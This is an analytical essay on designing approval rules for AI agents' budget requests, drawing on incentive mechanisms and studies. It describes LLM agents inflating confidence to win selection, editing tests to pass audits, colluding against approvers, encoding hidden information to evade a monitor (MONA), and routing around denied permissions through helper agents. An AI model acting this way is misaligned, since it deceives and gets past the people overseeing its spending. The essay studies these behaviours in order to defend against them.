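If b is 1, deterring an agent with a 30% chance from reporting 50% takes a weight of at least 25, because 1/0.2² = 25. An agent with a 45% chance only has to exaggerate by 0.05, which raises the minimum weight to 400. At 49%, the minimum is 10,000. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues prove in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* that no finite weight is enough for every case. The penalty shrinks toward zero as the exaggeration gets smaller, but the benefit of approval stays the same.

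Requests just below the cutoff also do the least harm if approved, so the proof is less worrying for an approver than it sounds. Suppose again that 1,000 repairs have chances of success spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and that every agent exaggerates whenever that would increase its reward.

| Weight on accuracy | Lowest chance that gets approved | Wrong approvals | Approver's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
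| 4 | 0% | 500 | $0 |
| 25 | 30% | 200 | $1,050 |
| 100 | 40% | 100 | $1,200 |
| 400 | 45% | 50 | $1,237.50 |

A weight of 100 doesn't make the agents honest, but it leaves the approver only $50 short of a perfect approver's $1,250.

An approver who knows b and η could also raise the cutoff. With a weight of 25, an agent benefits from exaggerating by up to 20 points if that gets its request approved. If the approver demands 70%, agents with chances above 50% will claim at least 70%, and agents with lower chances won't. The approver then makes the right decision every time, even though many of the claims are false. However, the approver also refuses any agent that truthfully reports a 60% chance.

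### Models raise their confidence to get selected

Zhou and colleagues tested whether language models exaggerate when selection depends on their stated confidence. For each of 200 web-search queries, six agents found material, and a coordinator could use the work of only two. Four of the agents ran on small Qwen models and two on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

The researchers fixed each agent's findings, supporting evidence and initial confidence, so that only its reported confidence could change. They then asked the same model to report its confidence again under three descriptions of what it stood to gain.

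| Payoff described to the model | Change in stated confidence | Agents that crossed the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% |
| Selection | +0.218 | 95.8% |
| Selection plus a Brier score | +0.070 | 51.6% |

The changes are on a scale from 0 to 1 and are measured against asking again without a payoff. The last column covers agents whose initial confidence was too low for selection. When selection was the only payoff, nearly all of them raised their confidence enough to be selected.

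Adding the Brier score cut the average exaggeration by about two-thirds, but half of the agents still crossed the cutoff. This is expected from the formula, which penalizes a small exaggeration only slightly, even when it changes the decision. The penalty was also weak because selection was worth 1 and accuracy had a weight of 1, so any exaggeration that won selection was worth the penalty. Agents that maximized their reward would all have crossed the cutoff, and a heavier weight on accuracy would probably have deterred more agents.

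This may be the closest experiment so far to overselling in a resource request, because the agents competed for someone's limited attention while the evidence stayed the same. But the prompts described what the models would gain, so the models may simply have been responding to those stated incentives. An agent that asks for $5 in an office usually gets no such description.

Better calibration wouldn't remove the incentive to misreport. DeepSeek's initial confidence was much more accurate than that of the Qwen models. The researchers then used a program to choose each agent's most profitable report under the Brier score. On average, these reports differed from the agent's initial confidence by 0.67 for DeepSeek and about 0.2 for the Qwen models. Zhou and colleagues warn against concluding that DeepSeek is more strategic, because the difference also depends on how far an agent's honest belief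 is from the cutoff.

### Charging an agent for the rival it displaces

Zhou and colleagues propose a four-part remedy. To see how the parts fit together, suppose two agents want the last $5 in a budget, each for a repair worth $10 if it works. Agent A's repair has a 30% chance of working, and agent B truthfully claims a 60% chance for its own. Being selected is worth an extra $1 to either agent.

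The approver begins by subtracting that $1 from the selected agent's payoff, so that selection alone is worth nothing.

The approver also pays the selected agent the value of its result and charges it the value that everyone else loses because it was selected. If A is selected, it pays $6, the expected value of the repair that B could have made, and receives $10 if its own repair works. If A's repair has a 30% chance of working, A would receive $3 on average, so it would lose $3 by claiming 70% and winning. If the chance really were 70%, A would receive $7 on average and gain $1. A therefore gains from being selected only when its repair has a higher expected value than B's.

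These payments give A no reason to state its exact chance, since any claim below 60% has the same result. In one of the researchers' examples, an agent that believed its chance was 16.5% could have claimed anything from 1% to 36% with no loss. Adding a Brier score makes 16.5% the single best claim.

The last part is random audits, which save the approver from checking every outcome. If the approver checks one outcome in ten, it multiplies the outcome-based part of the reward by ten for each outcome checked. The agent's expected reward is then the same as if the approver checked everything.

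The charge comes from an idea in Groves (1973). *Incentives in Teams* describes pay rules that base each manager's pay on the other divisions' results as well as their own, which leads managers to report accurately and act like a team.

The same idea gives a simple rule for a single request with no rival. The agent receives $10 if the repair works and pays $5 for the extension either way. Its expected payoff is 10p − 5 dollars, the same as the approver's. This rule deters small exaggerations much better than a Brier score does. An agent with a 45% chance of success would lose 50 cents on average if approved, while a Brier score with a weight of $1 would cost it only a quarter of a cent on average for claiming 50%.

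### Is the charge worth the trouble?

Zhou and colleagues compared their full mechanism with a simpler one, compensated proper scoring, which only cancels the benefit of selection and adds a Brier score. They credit the idea to earlier work by Craig Boutilier. In theory, the simpler rule already makes honesty the best policy, because the agent can gain only from its score.

In this test, the models could use a tool that listed the expected payoff of every possible report but didn't mark the best one. The models still chose what to report.

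| Payoff rule | Average distance from initial belief | Crossed the cutoff | Selections that matched honest ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection plus a Brier score | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% |
| Compensated score | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| Full mechanism | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

Both remedies nearly eliminated exaggeration. The simpler one kept reports closer to the agents' beliefs and led to the right selection more often, but slightly fewer agents crossed the cutoff under the full mechanism.

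However, the test mostly shows that models can find the largest number in a table, since the honest report had the highest payoff under both remedies. Under the flawed Brier rule, in the first row, 75.3% of agents crossed the cutoff with the tool, compared with 51.6% without it in the earlier test. The tests differed in other ways too, but the tool seems to have helped models exploit the flaw, and a more capable agent might be able to do that without it.

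The full mechanism's advantage is that it tolerates mistakes better. An exaggeration that changed who got selected reduced an agent's payoff by about twice as much as under the simpler rule (0.65 compared with 0.34). When the researchers added random errors to the payoffs that agents saw, reports changed the selection in 11.2% of cases under the full mechanism and 18.6% under the simpler one. Raising the simpler rule's accuracy weight to about eight gave similar results, but made its accuracy payments eight times as large. These results came from a program that chose each agent's most profitable report, so they don't show how models behave under these rules.

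The researchers also had the program choose reports for agents that diagnosed 50 database faults. Six specialist agents investigated each fault, and a coordinator could follow up on two of their diagnoses. Success rose from 62.7% under the flawed Brier rule to 90.7% under the full mechanism. The compensated score also matched the honest selections on every fault, so the improvement came from honest reports, not the extra charge.

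### Benefits that the approver doesn't know about

Both remedies require the approver to know how much the agent gains from approval. When Zhou and colleagues set the assumed benefit 5% off its true value, the share of queries with the correct selection fell from 100% to 46.5% under the full mechanism and to about 15% under the compensated score. They also prove that any leftover benefit, however small, can make exaggeration worthwhile for some agents near the cutoff.

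For a budget, small errors in the rewards do little harm. Suppose agents receive $10 for a working repair and pay $5 for the extension, but approval also brings them a benefit worth 50 cents that nobody has accounted for. They would ask for the extension whenever their chance of success was above 45%, and over the same 1,000 repairs the approver would lose only $12.50. If the hidden benefit were $3, they would ask whenever the chance was above 20%, and the approver would lose $450.

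An agent could plausibly have a hidden benefit of $3, because its developer may have trained it for months to finish tasks no matter what, before the approver wrote a payment rule.

### What would the refused repair have done?

A request can be scored for accuracy only if there is an outcome to compare it with. In the search experiment, the researchers could check whether the material the coordinator didn't select was relevant, because it still existed. When a repair request is refused, the repair never happens, so there is no result to check.

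Scoring only approved requests doesn't solve this. Suppose the approver fines each approved agent 25 × (r − y)² and approval is worth 1. An honest agent with a 60% chance of success would pay an average fine of 6 to gain 1, so it would rather be refused, even though the approver would gain from granting the request. If the approver instead pays a bonus for accuracy, every approved request earns something and refused ones earn nothing, which gives agents another reason to seek approval.

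The approver could instead fund some refused requests at random. An approver should refuse 500 of the 1,000 repairs, and funding those would lose $2.50 each on average. Funding one in ten of them would lose $125, a tenth of what a perfect approver gains. This is affordable for $5 repairs, but much less so for a month of computing time.

Rare checks also make payments to the agent erratic. With six agents and a one-in-ten chance of checking each, more than half of the rounds in Zhou and colleagues' simulations contained no check at all. The variance in payments was 15 times as large as when every outcome was checked in the search task, and 30 times as large in the database task. For example, instead of earning $10 for every working repair, an agent would earn $100 one time in ten and nothing the rest of the time. The average is the same, but a developer would probably need many more examples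 to train an agent on such a noisy reward.

An approver who only needs to say yes or no can avoid most of this by paying the agent $10 for a working repair and charging it $5 for the extension. This rule depends only on the outcomes of approved repairs. The approver doesn't learn the agent's exact chance of success, but doesn't need to, because the agent loses money on average if it asks when the chance is below one half. The rule works less well when agents compete, since the approver then has to compare their claims. When Zhou and colleagues left out the accuracy score in the search task, only 70.2% of selections matched the honest ones.

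### When the agent can influence the audit

All of these rules reward an agent for what the audit finds. If the audit is a set of tests that the agent can edit, the agent may be able to make a failed repair look like a success. If it can do this for 30% of failed repairs, a repair with a 30% chance of working has a 51% chance of passing the audit. The agent can truthfully predict a 51% chance of passing and get approved. On average, the agent then profits and the approver loses $2.

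An agent can also improve its accuracy score by making its forecast come true. If the reward depends only on accuracy, an agent with a 30% chance of success can report 0%, fail on purpose and get a perfect score. Zhou and colleagues rule out this behaviour by assuming that agents finish their work before they report their confidence. An agent requesting resources for future work reports its confidence first, while it still controls much of what happens next.

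### Agents that cooperate against the approver

Groves payments can also fail when agents coordinate. In *Groves Mechanism vs Profit Sharing for Corporate Budgeting* (Arnold, Ponick and Schenk-Mathes, 2006), pairs of people played managers of two divisions that shared a limited resource. Each manager reported how productive their division was, and a computer divided the resource based on these reports. Under the Groves rule, each manager earned a share of their own division's actual profit and a share of the profit implied by their partner's report.

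Honesty was always the best individual choice under this rule. But if both managers exaggerated, each raised the other's reward. In one example, managers earned 8.4 points each when both were honest and 10.2 each when both claimed the maximum.

Without communication, 44% of reports were truthful. When partners could chat anonymously before reporting, 21.5% were. Partners kept over 95% of their deals to exaggerate, even in the last round, although nothing enforced them. Arnold and colleagues then added a one-in-ten chance of an audit that took away a dishonest manager's pay for the round. Average exaggeration fell to about the level seen without chat, but pairs kept making deals and mostly honored them.

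Many people also didn't understand the rule. Of those who couldn't chat, only 63% correctly said afterwards that honesty had been their best strategy. Language models may find such rules easier to understand, but they may also be better at coordinating, since agents in a company often run on the same model and share files. The mechanism that Zhou and colleagues propose is also vulnerable to collusion, which they leave to future work. In the example with the last $5, if B agreed to claim 10% instead of 60%, the charge to A would fall from $6 to $1. The two agents could then take turns winning at a low charge.

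In Arnold and colleagues' experiment, a simpler rule gave both managers a share of the firm's total actual profit. Chatting then helped them divide the resource efficiently, and the firm lost less money than under any version of the Groves rule. A similar rule for agents would reward all of them for the total value of finished repairs minus the total money spent, so they would gain nothing by exaggerating together.

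Sharing the total has its own problems. *The Groves Scheme, Profit Sharing and Moral Hazard* points out that the standard arguments for honesty under both rules assume that managers don't mind effort. An AI agent trained to keep its runs short might behave as if it did mind. In a team of 50 agents, one bad request barely changes the total, so it would be hard for a developer to use the total to train any single agent.

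### Does describing a payoff work like training on it?

Most of these theories assume that an agent does whatever earns the most reward, but a language model given a description of the rewards may not. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) tested two Llama models in a bidding task in which honest bidding was the best strategy. One model bid its true value, 90, in all 30 trials. The other model's bids ranged from 75 to 100, and only one matched its true value. In an early run, a software bug made the honest model seem less truthful by reading the first number in its answer instead of the last.

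Models can also be honest when the rules don't guarantee that honesty is the best strategy. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, studied rules for matching people to places, such as students to schools. Models reported their preferences truthfully much more often than people had in comparable experiments, but they weren't always more truthful under a rule with that guarantee than under one without it. Some of their honesty seems to come from something other than incentives, perhaps their earlier training. An approver may benefit from that honesty without designing rewards to produce it, but can't count on it to last through further training on approvals.

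An agent trained on a payoff doesn't have to understand the rule behind it, so a sound rule might work better in training than in a prompt, even for a model that would misread the description. But agents in training also tend to find flaws that no one intended, as when Cursor's agent learned to make broken tool calls to avoid bad scores. If a rule ignores a hidden benefit or relies on tests that the agent can edit, training could teach the agent to exploit that flaw. Zhou and colleagues didn't train any model on their payoffs, so their results don't show whether training would work better than prompting or teach the agent to exploit the rule.

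## How can approvers tie requests to evidence?

Approvers can change what a request must contain and what else they read before deciding. They usually can't redesign the agent's rewards, because the developer has finished training the agent by the time they see its first request.

### The repair request as a form

Suppose the agent with the unfinished $10 repair writes: "The repair is nearly done. All but one of the tests now pass, and I have isolated the cause of the last failure. I am about 70% confident that I can finish with another $5."

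The same request could arrive as a form, with most of the answers coming from somewhere other than the agent.

| Question | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| What is a finished repair worth? | $10 | Approver |
| What will finishing cost? | $5 | Forecast from past repairs |
| Which tests passed at the start, and which pass now? | 11 of 12 at the start, the same 11 now | Test record |
| What has the agent tried? | Four fixes, none of which passed test 12 | Log, with a link to each attempt |
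| How often do repairs like this succeed from here? | 30 of the last 100 | Past outcomes |
| What will the agent do differently? (30 words at most) | "Test 12 fails only on dates before 1970. I will correct how the program converts them, which none of the four fixes changed." | Agent |
| What is the cheapest way to find out whether that will work? | $1, to try the conversion on ten old dates | Agent |

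The approver can now see that "all but one of the tests now pass" is true but irrelevant, because the same 11 tests passed before the agent began. At a 30% chance of success, the approver should refuse the full $5 unless the repair is holding up a release and is worth $20. The approver knows whether that is the case without the agent's help.

The approver still has to judge whether the fifth idea is better than the first four. With the links, they can confirm in about a minute that none of the earlier fixes touched the date conversion. If none did, spending $1 on the cheap test is reasonable.

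### Do people use the links?

Research on linking claims to evidence has had mixed results. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) asked 26 NASA researchers to edit AI-written text about four papers on Mars missions with a chatbot's help. One version of the chatbot gave ordinary source citations with its answers. The other split each answer into separate claims, matched them to evidence in the papers and marked those without support.

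The researchers trusted the model less when they saw the separate claims (3.68 versus 4.22 on a seven-point scale). But they kept about as much of its text as before and found the interface harder to use. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suspect that people short of time relied on the text to avoid tedious work. An approver might act on distrust more readily, because refusing a request is much less work than rewriting 300 words. The result is still a reason to keep the form short.

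A word limit also restricts how much an agent can argue. Limits on speed and length together removed AI's lead over coached debaters. An agent with only 30 words may leave out its doubts before its good news, so the form copies the bad news from the log.

Approvers may stop reading a form that always looks the same. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites earlier research in which people accepted consent dialogs out of habit when the dialogs resembled familiar boilerplate. Putting the most unusual answer at the top of the form might help.

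### Deciding from records alone

An approver could ignore the agent's two answers and decide from the rest. This is the only measure here that anyone has tested on decisions about extending an agent's budget, and most of Ramp's controllers did no better than chance with it. They made no mistakes once they knew each task's odds, so the quality of the records probably matters more than who reads them. Giving an AI approver the agent's arguments to make up for poor records would be risky, because *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that a requester's arguments can also sway AI approvers.

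The records have to cover the agent's whole run. Microsoft says most cost-control tools track each model call separately, while a run may include retries, helper agents and other services. It recommends labeling every call with an identifier for its run. Without one, the approver might not notice that two helper agents have already spent $5 each on the same repair.

### Budgets computed from past tasks

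Better initial budgets would prevent some requests. Asking the agent what it needs is a poor way to set them, because underestimates like those Bai and colleagues found would soon lead to more requests.

In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) instead trained small statistical models on records of past runs, including 11,712 they collected from 240 tasks. The models update their forecast after each call to the language model, using signs such as how many steps of the agent's plan remain and how many calls have made no progress.

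Before a software repair began, the forecast of GPT-5.4's token use was off by 144,000 tokens on average, hardly better than the agent's own estimate, which was off by 152,000. Once work was under way, the forecast of remaining token use was off by 80,000 on average, compared with 126,000 for the agent's estimate. Such a forecast is therefore most useful to an approver when an agent asks for an extension, because by then the forecast can draw on a record of the current run.

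The method does worse on unfamiliar work. On a new type of task, its error partway through a run was 47% larger than the error in the agent's own estimate. After 20 examples of the new type, its error was 15% smaller than the agent's.

Ouyang and colleagues also replayed 288 recorded repairs, using the forecasts to decide when to stop each run. This used 21.3% fewer tokens than a fixed budget, and just as many runs reached their recorded end. But a run can reach its end without fixing the problem, so a cost forecast can supply the $5 figure in the form but not the 30%.

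A company could go further and give the agent no say in its budget. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, describe software that divides a task into fixed parts, calculates a token budget for each from ordinary past runs, and issues it only once. The agent doesn't get a new budget for retrying or replanning. An interrupted part can draw on a small reserve of tokens that nobody can refill during the run. The researchers designed the system to defend against attackers who trick agents into wasting tokens, and report that it limited total token use without harming normal tasks.

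Chen and colleagues also freeze the figures from past runs, so an agent can't raise its next budget by using up its current one. But the frozen figures go out of date whenever a new model works differently.

### A dollar first

The $1 test in the form is a staged grant, in which the approver pays for a small step and releases the rest of the money only if that step goes well. Suppose the test passes for 90% of the repairs that would work and 20% of those that wouldn't. Finishing the repair after a pass costs another $4. The last column shows what happens if the agent can make the test pass for 80% of the repairs that wouldn't work.

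| True chance of success | Gain from $5 at once | Gain from $1, then $4 after a pass | Gain if the agent can game the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −$2.00 | +$0.06 | −$1.62 |
| 70% | +$2.00 | +$2.54 | +$1.82 |

Staging nearly eliminates the harm from overselling here. An approver who believes the false 70% still pays the first dollar, but if the test fails, they should lower their estimate to about 23% and stop paying. Staging also makes the honest request more valuable to the approver, because some failed repairs cost only the first dollar. Most of the benefit disappears if the agent can influence the test, so the approver or a separate program should choose the ten dates.

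Several systems already have parts of this design. *Budget & Economics System*, the documentation for an open-source coding agent, describes a dialog that appears when the budget is nearly gone. A user can grant at most three extensions per session by default, at least two minutes apart, and the software refuses the extension if nobody answers within a minute. A cap like this prevents the endless extensions that can follow when an agent sincerely keeps asking for another $5.

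*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* makes repeated requests more expensive, in a scheme for access permissions that could be adapted to money. Each new request costs its normal price multiplied by

1 + λ × (the sum of 2^(−age/T) over earlier requests),

where age is the time since an earlier request, T is the time in which its effect halves, and λ sets how steep the increase is. With λ at one half, an agent that has just made two requests pays double for a third. After a wait of T, it pays 1.5 times the normal price. Refused requests count too, so asking repeatedly until someone says yes is expensive. Any extra that the owner approves is only for the approved use and expires with it.

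The approver and agent should agree on milestones before the work starts. Otherwise, the agent may choose ones it has already reached. Ye and Tan's contracts list measurable success criteria and stopping conditions in advance. They also prevent an agent from giving its helpers more budget than it has. In the system that Chen and colleagues describe, the next part of a task opens only after software confirms that the previous part is complete, for example by checking an order in a database. Such checks are harder for a repair, and harder still for research, where a milestone such as "understand the problem" leaves no database record to check.

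None of these sources compares approvers' decisions with and without stages, so the case for staged grants depends mostly on calculations like those in the table.

### Audits after the decision

An approver who can't read every log can read a random sample. If spending five minutes on a log costs $5, auditing one request in 20 costs an average of 25 cents per request. The approver should compare the claims in each sampled request with what the log showed when the agent made them, because a repair can succeed by luck even when the agent's claim was false.

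Random audits do little if they affect only the requests they catch. In the copying example, auditing 5% of requests would lower the success rate of confident ones from 70% to 66.5%, still far above the 20% for candid ones. To have more effect, a failed audit has to count against other requests too. If the company stopped using a template as soon as an audit found one false claim in it, a template behind 50 false requests would have only about an 8% chance of going undetected, provided the auditor recognizes false claims.

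An auditor can also look for patterns across requests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests checking whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user tires. It also recommends that the person overseeing an agent not benefit when its output is approved. This is awkward for budgets because the manager who needs the repair is usually the person who knows what it is worth. That manager could state the value and let a colleague decide.

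### Telling approvers what happened

Feedback made people much warier of an AI that had been wrong four times in a row, so approvers should learn how the repairs they approved turned out. The easiest place to tell them is on the next request form, with a line such as "this agent has made 20 claims that it rated about 70% likely, and 6 came true", so they don't have to remember past results.

The record has to be specific to one version of the agent, since an update can make it obsolete. It also covers only approved requests. If approvers mostly grant strong requests, the recorded success rate will overestimate how often weak ones would succeed.

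### Keeping approval out of the reward

Developers can also train agents so that they gain nothing from persuading approvers. They can start by not counting an approval as a success, but an agent rewarded for finished repairs still gains from every extension it gets.

A developer could go further and decide on extensions during training without reading the requests, for instance at random or from a cost forecast. The wording of a request would then not affect the reward on average, so training would encourage neither overselling nor clear, accurate requests. The developer would have to reward clarity and accuracy separately with one of the scoring schemes.

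### Charging agents for what they use

An agent has a reason to use resources carefully if using them lowers its reward. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* compares eleven ways of rewarding small models, most of which penalize the agent for exceeding its budget or for using resources at all. The agents saw their remaining budget at every turn.

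A simple rule that gave agents the full reward for succeeding within budget and nothing if they overspent did surprisingly well. Averaged over budgets, their success rate was 3.3 percentage points below the best method at each budget. A harsher rule took away a point for any overspending, even if the task succeeded. It generally kept agents within budget most reliably, but left their success rate 6.0 percentage points behind the best method. The paper suggests that the penalty made agents hesitant near the limit.

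The trained agents also used their turns more efficiently when they had fewer of them. With 10 turns, three of the best-trained agents made about 1.9 requests for data per turn, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 when they had 32 turns. An agent rewarded only for finishing tasks made about one per turn however many turns it had.

None of these agents could ask for more, so the experiment doesn't show how charging would affect requests. A charge could easily be too high. For the 1,000 repairs with chances spread evenly from 0 to 100%, suppose an extension costs the approver $5 and the agent earns $10 for a working repair. If the agent paid $8 for an extension, it would ask only when its chance was above 80%, and the approver would gain $800 instead of $1,250. If it paid only $2, it would ask whenever its chance was above 20%, and the approver would again gain $800. The approver would see the bad requests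 made at $2 but wouldn't see the worthwhile requests that the $8 charge deterred.

### MONA and the long setup

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an early step with rewards that arrive later. An agent could therefore learn to prepare for a request well in advance, for example by writing easy tests so that it can later report that they pass. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a way to remove that incentive. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and the reward for each step is

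immediate reward + the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later.

The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer, because later outcomes don't count towards the reward for a step.

The Google DeepMind researchers tried this in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program, which the researchers scored on those tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy, and its programs did badly on a separate set of tests. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its programs were better.

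In the second, a model had to summarize a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary alone. Nationality predicted the right answer, and ordinary training taught the model to convey it through how positive or negative the summary sounded, which hid it from a monitor. A model trained with MONA didn't do this. In the third, a grid game, ordinary training taught an agent to block a camera so that it could score twice.

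MONA wouldn't prevent overselling, because a persuasive request is a single step. Farquhar and colleagues say the method doesn't solve single-step reward hacking, such as telling users what they want to hear, and that the agent still has an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval. They also warn that letting an agent explain an action before the overseer scores it can make this kind of hacking more likely, and a justification for more money is an explanation of that kind.

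A developer also can't simply combine MONA with rewards for working repairs. When Farquhar and colleagues let a fixed model finish the loan task and used the result as the overseer's estimate, the agent again learned to pass on the nationality. Rewarding outcomes discourages a false claim in a single request but restores the incentive to set up a misleading result over many steps. The researchers don't recommend MONA for today's systems and suggest better monitoring first.

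The quality of the overseer also matters. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) used the grid game to test overseers that were trained models. In the original data, ordinary training led to a cheating rate of 91.5%, and MONA with a perfect overseer led to none. With the best trained overseer, Heath's agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. Heath's training runs were very short, so the agent had probably learned too little to either cheat or do the task.

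### Answers that a weaker checker can verify

Another approach is to train a model to write answers that are easy to check. The best-known early version is *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, OpenAI, 2024). A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions to school mathematics problems from incorrect ones. A much larger model, the prover, earns a reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions when its role is "helpful" and with incorrect ones when its role is "sneaky". After each round, the verifier trains again with the new solutions included.

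As training went on, people given 45 seconds per solution became better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones, although the part of the study on sneaky solutions may have had design flaws. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a model only to be correct, its solutions became harder for people to judge.

Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that making solutions checkable lowered accuracy to about 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be correct. They avoided this loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution in a form that the verifier can check. The translated answers were right 56.9% of the time, almost the same as the solver's 57.0%, while a single model that did both jobs was right only 22.3% of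 the time. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

This division of labour suits resource requests. One agent would do the repair, and a separate model would use its log to fill in the form. The developer could train a verifier on past forms and outcomes, while a sneaky writer makes the best case it can for failed repairs.

But the method depends on known right answers, as in arithmetic. A repair with a 30% chance of working sometimes works, so the verifier could learn only the odds and would need many more examples. It would also need outcomes for weak requests, and approvers refuse most of those. Kirchner and colleagues tested the method only on school mathematics, and neither study involved requests for resources.

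### What stricter review costs

These checks take time. If a $5 extension came in five stages and each took the approver one minute at $60 an hour, the reviews would cost as much as the work. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited and argues, from a model rather than a study of real reviewers, that a system that requests approval 300 times can be less safe than one that does so five times, because the reviewer gets tired. There is some evidence from real users, who had turned off excessive prompts in 80 of the 290 reports that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined.

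For small repairs, software should probably release money automatically up to the forecast cost, as long as the agreed tests keep passing, and involve a person only beyond that. The approver can then spend five minutes on a $500 request instead of a $5 one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes an Amazon service that lets a person change the details of an action before it runs. A budget form should likewise let an approver change the amount, for example to approve $1 of a $5 request.

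Waiting for approval also causes problems when the work is urgent. A rule that refuses requests after a minute of silence protects the budget but can block a good repair because the approver is away. Paperclip's agents wait for an answer instead, which avoids that refusal but doesn't help if the release is due in an hour.

Some sound requests are hard to document. An agent that has noticed something odd in a dataset may have no failed test to link to and no similar tasks to compare with. If its chance of success is really 70%, each refusal costs the approver an expected $2, and an approver using a strict form would refuse every time. A small monthly allowance for requests without much evidence would limit that loss and let the approver find out how often such hunches work.

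Refusing a request doesn't always stop the spending either. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents are designed to look for another route when someone denies them a permission. An agent that can't get $5 for a repair might hand the work to a helper with its own budget, unless the two share a limit.

Agents will also learn to game the form once approvals depend on it. If they choose how to describe their tasks, an agent whose repair has a 30% chance of success might label it a "date-format bug" because 80% of those repairs succeed. It could also link to a real test that is unrelated to the fault, or propose a $1 trial that it knows will pass. The approver's software should choose the comparison group and the trial wherever it can, and auditors should first check the answers the agent supplied itself.
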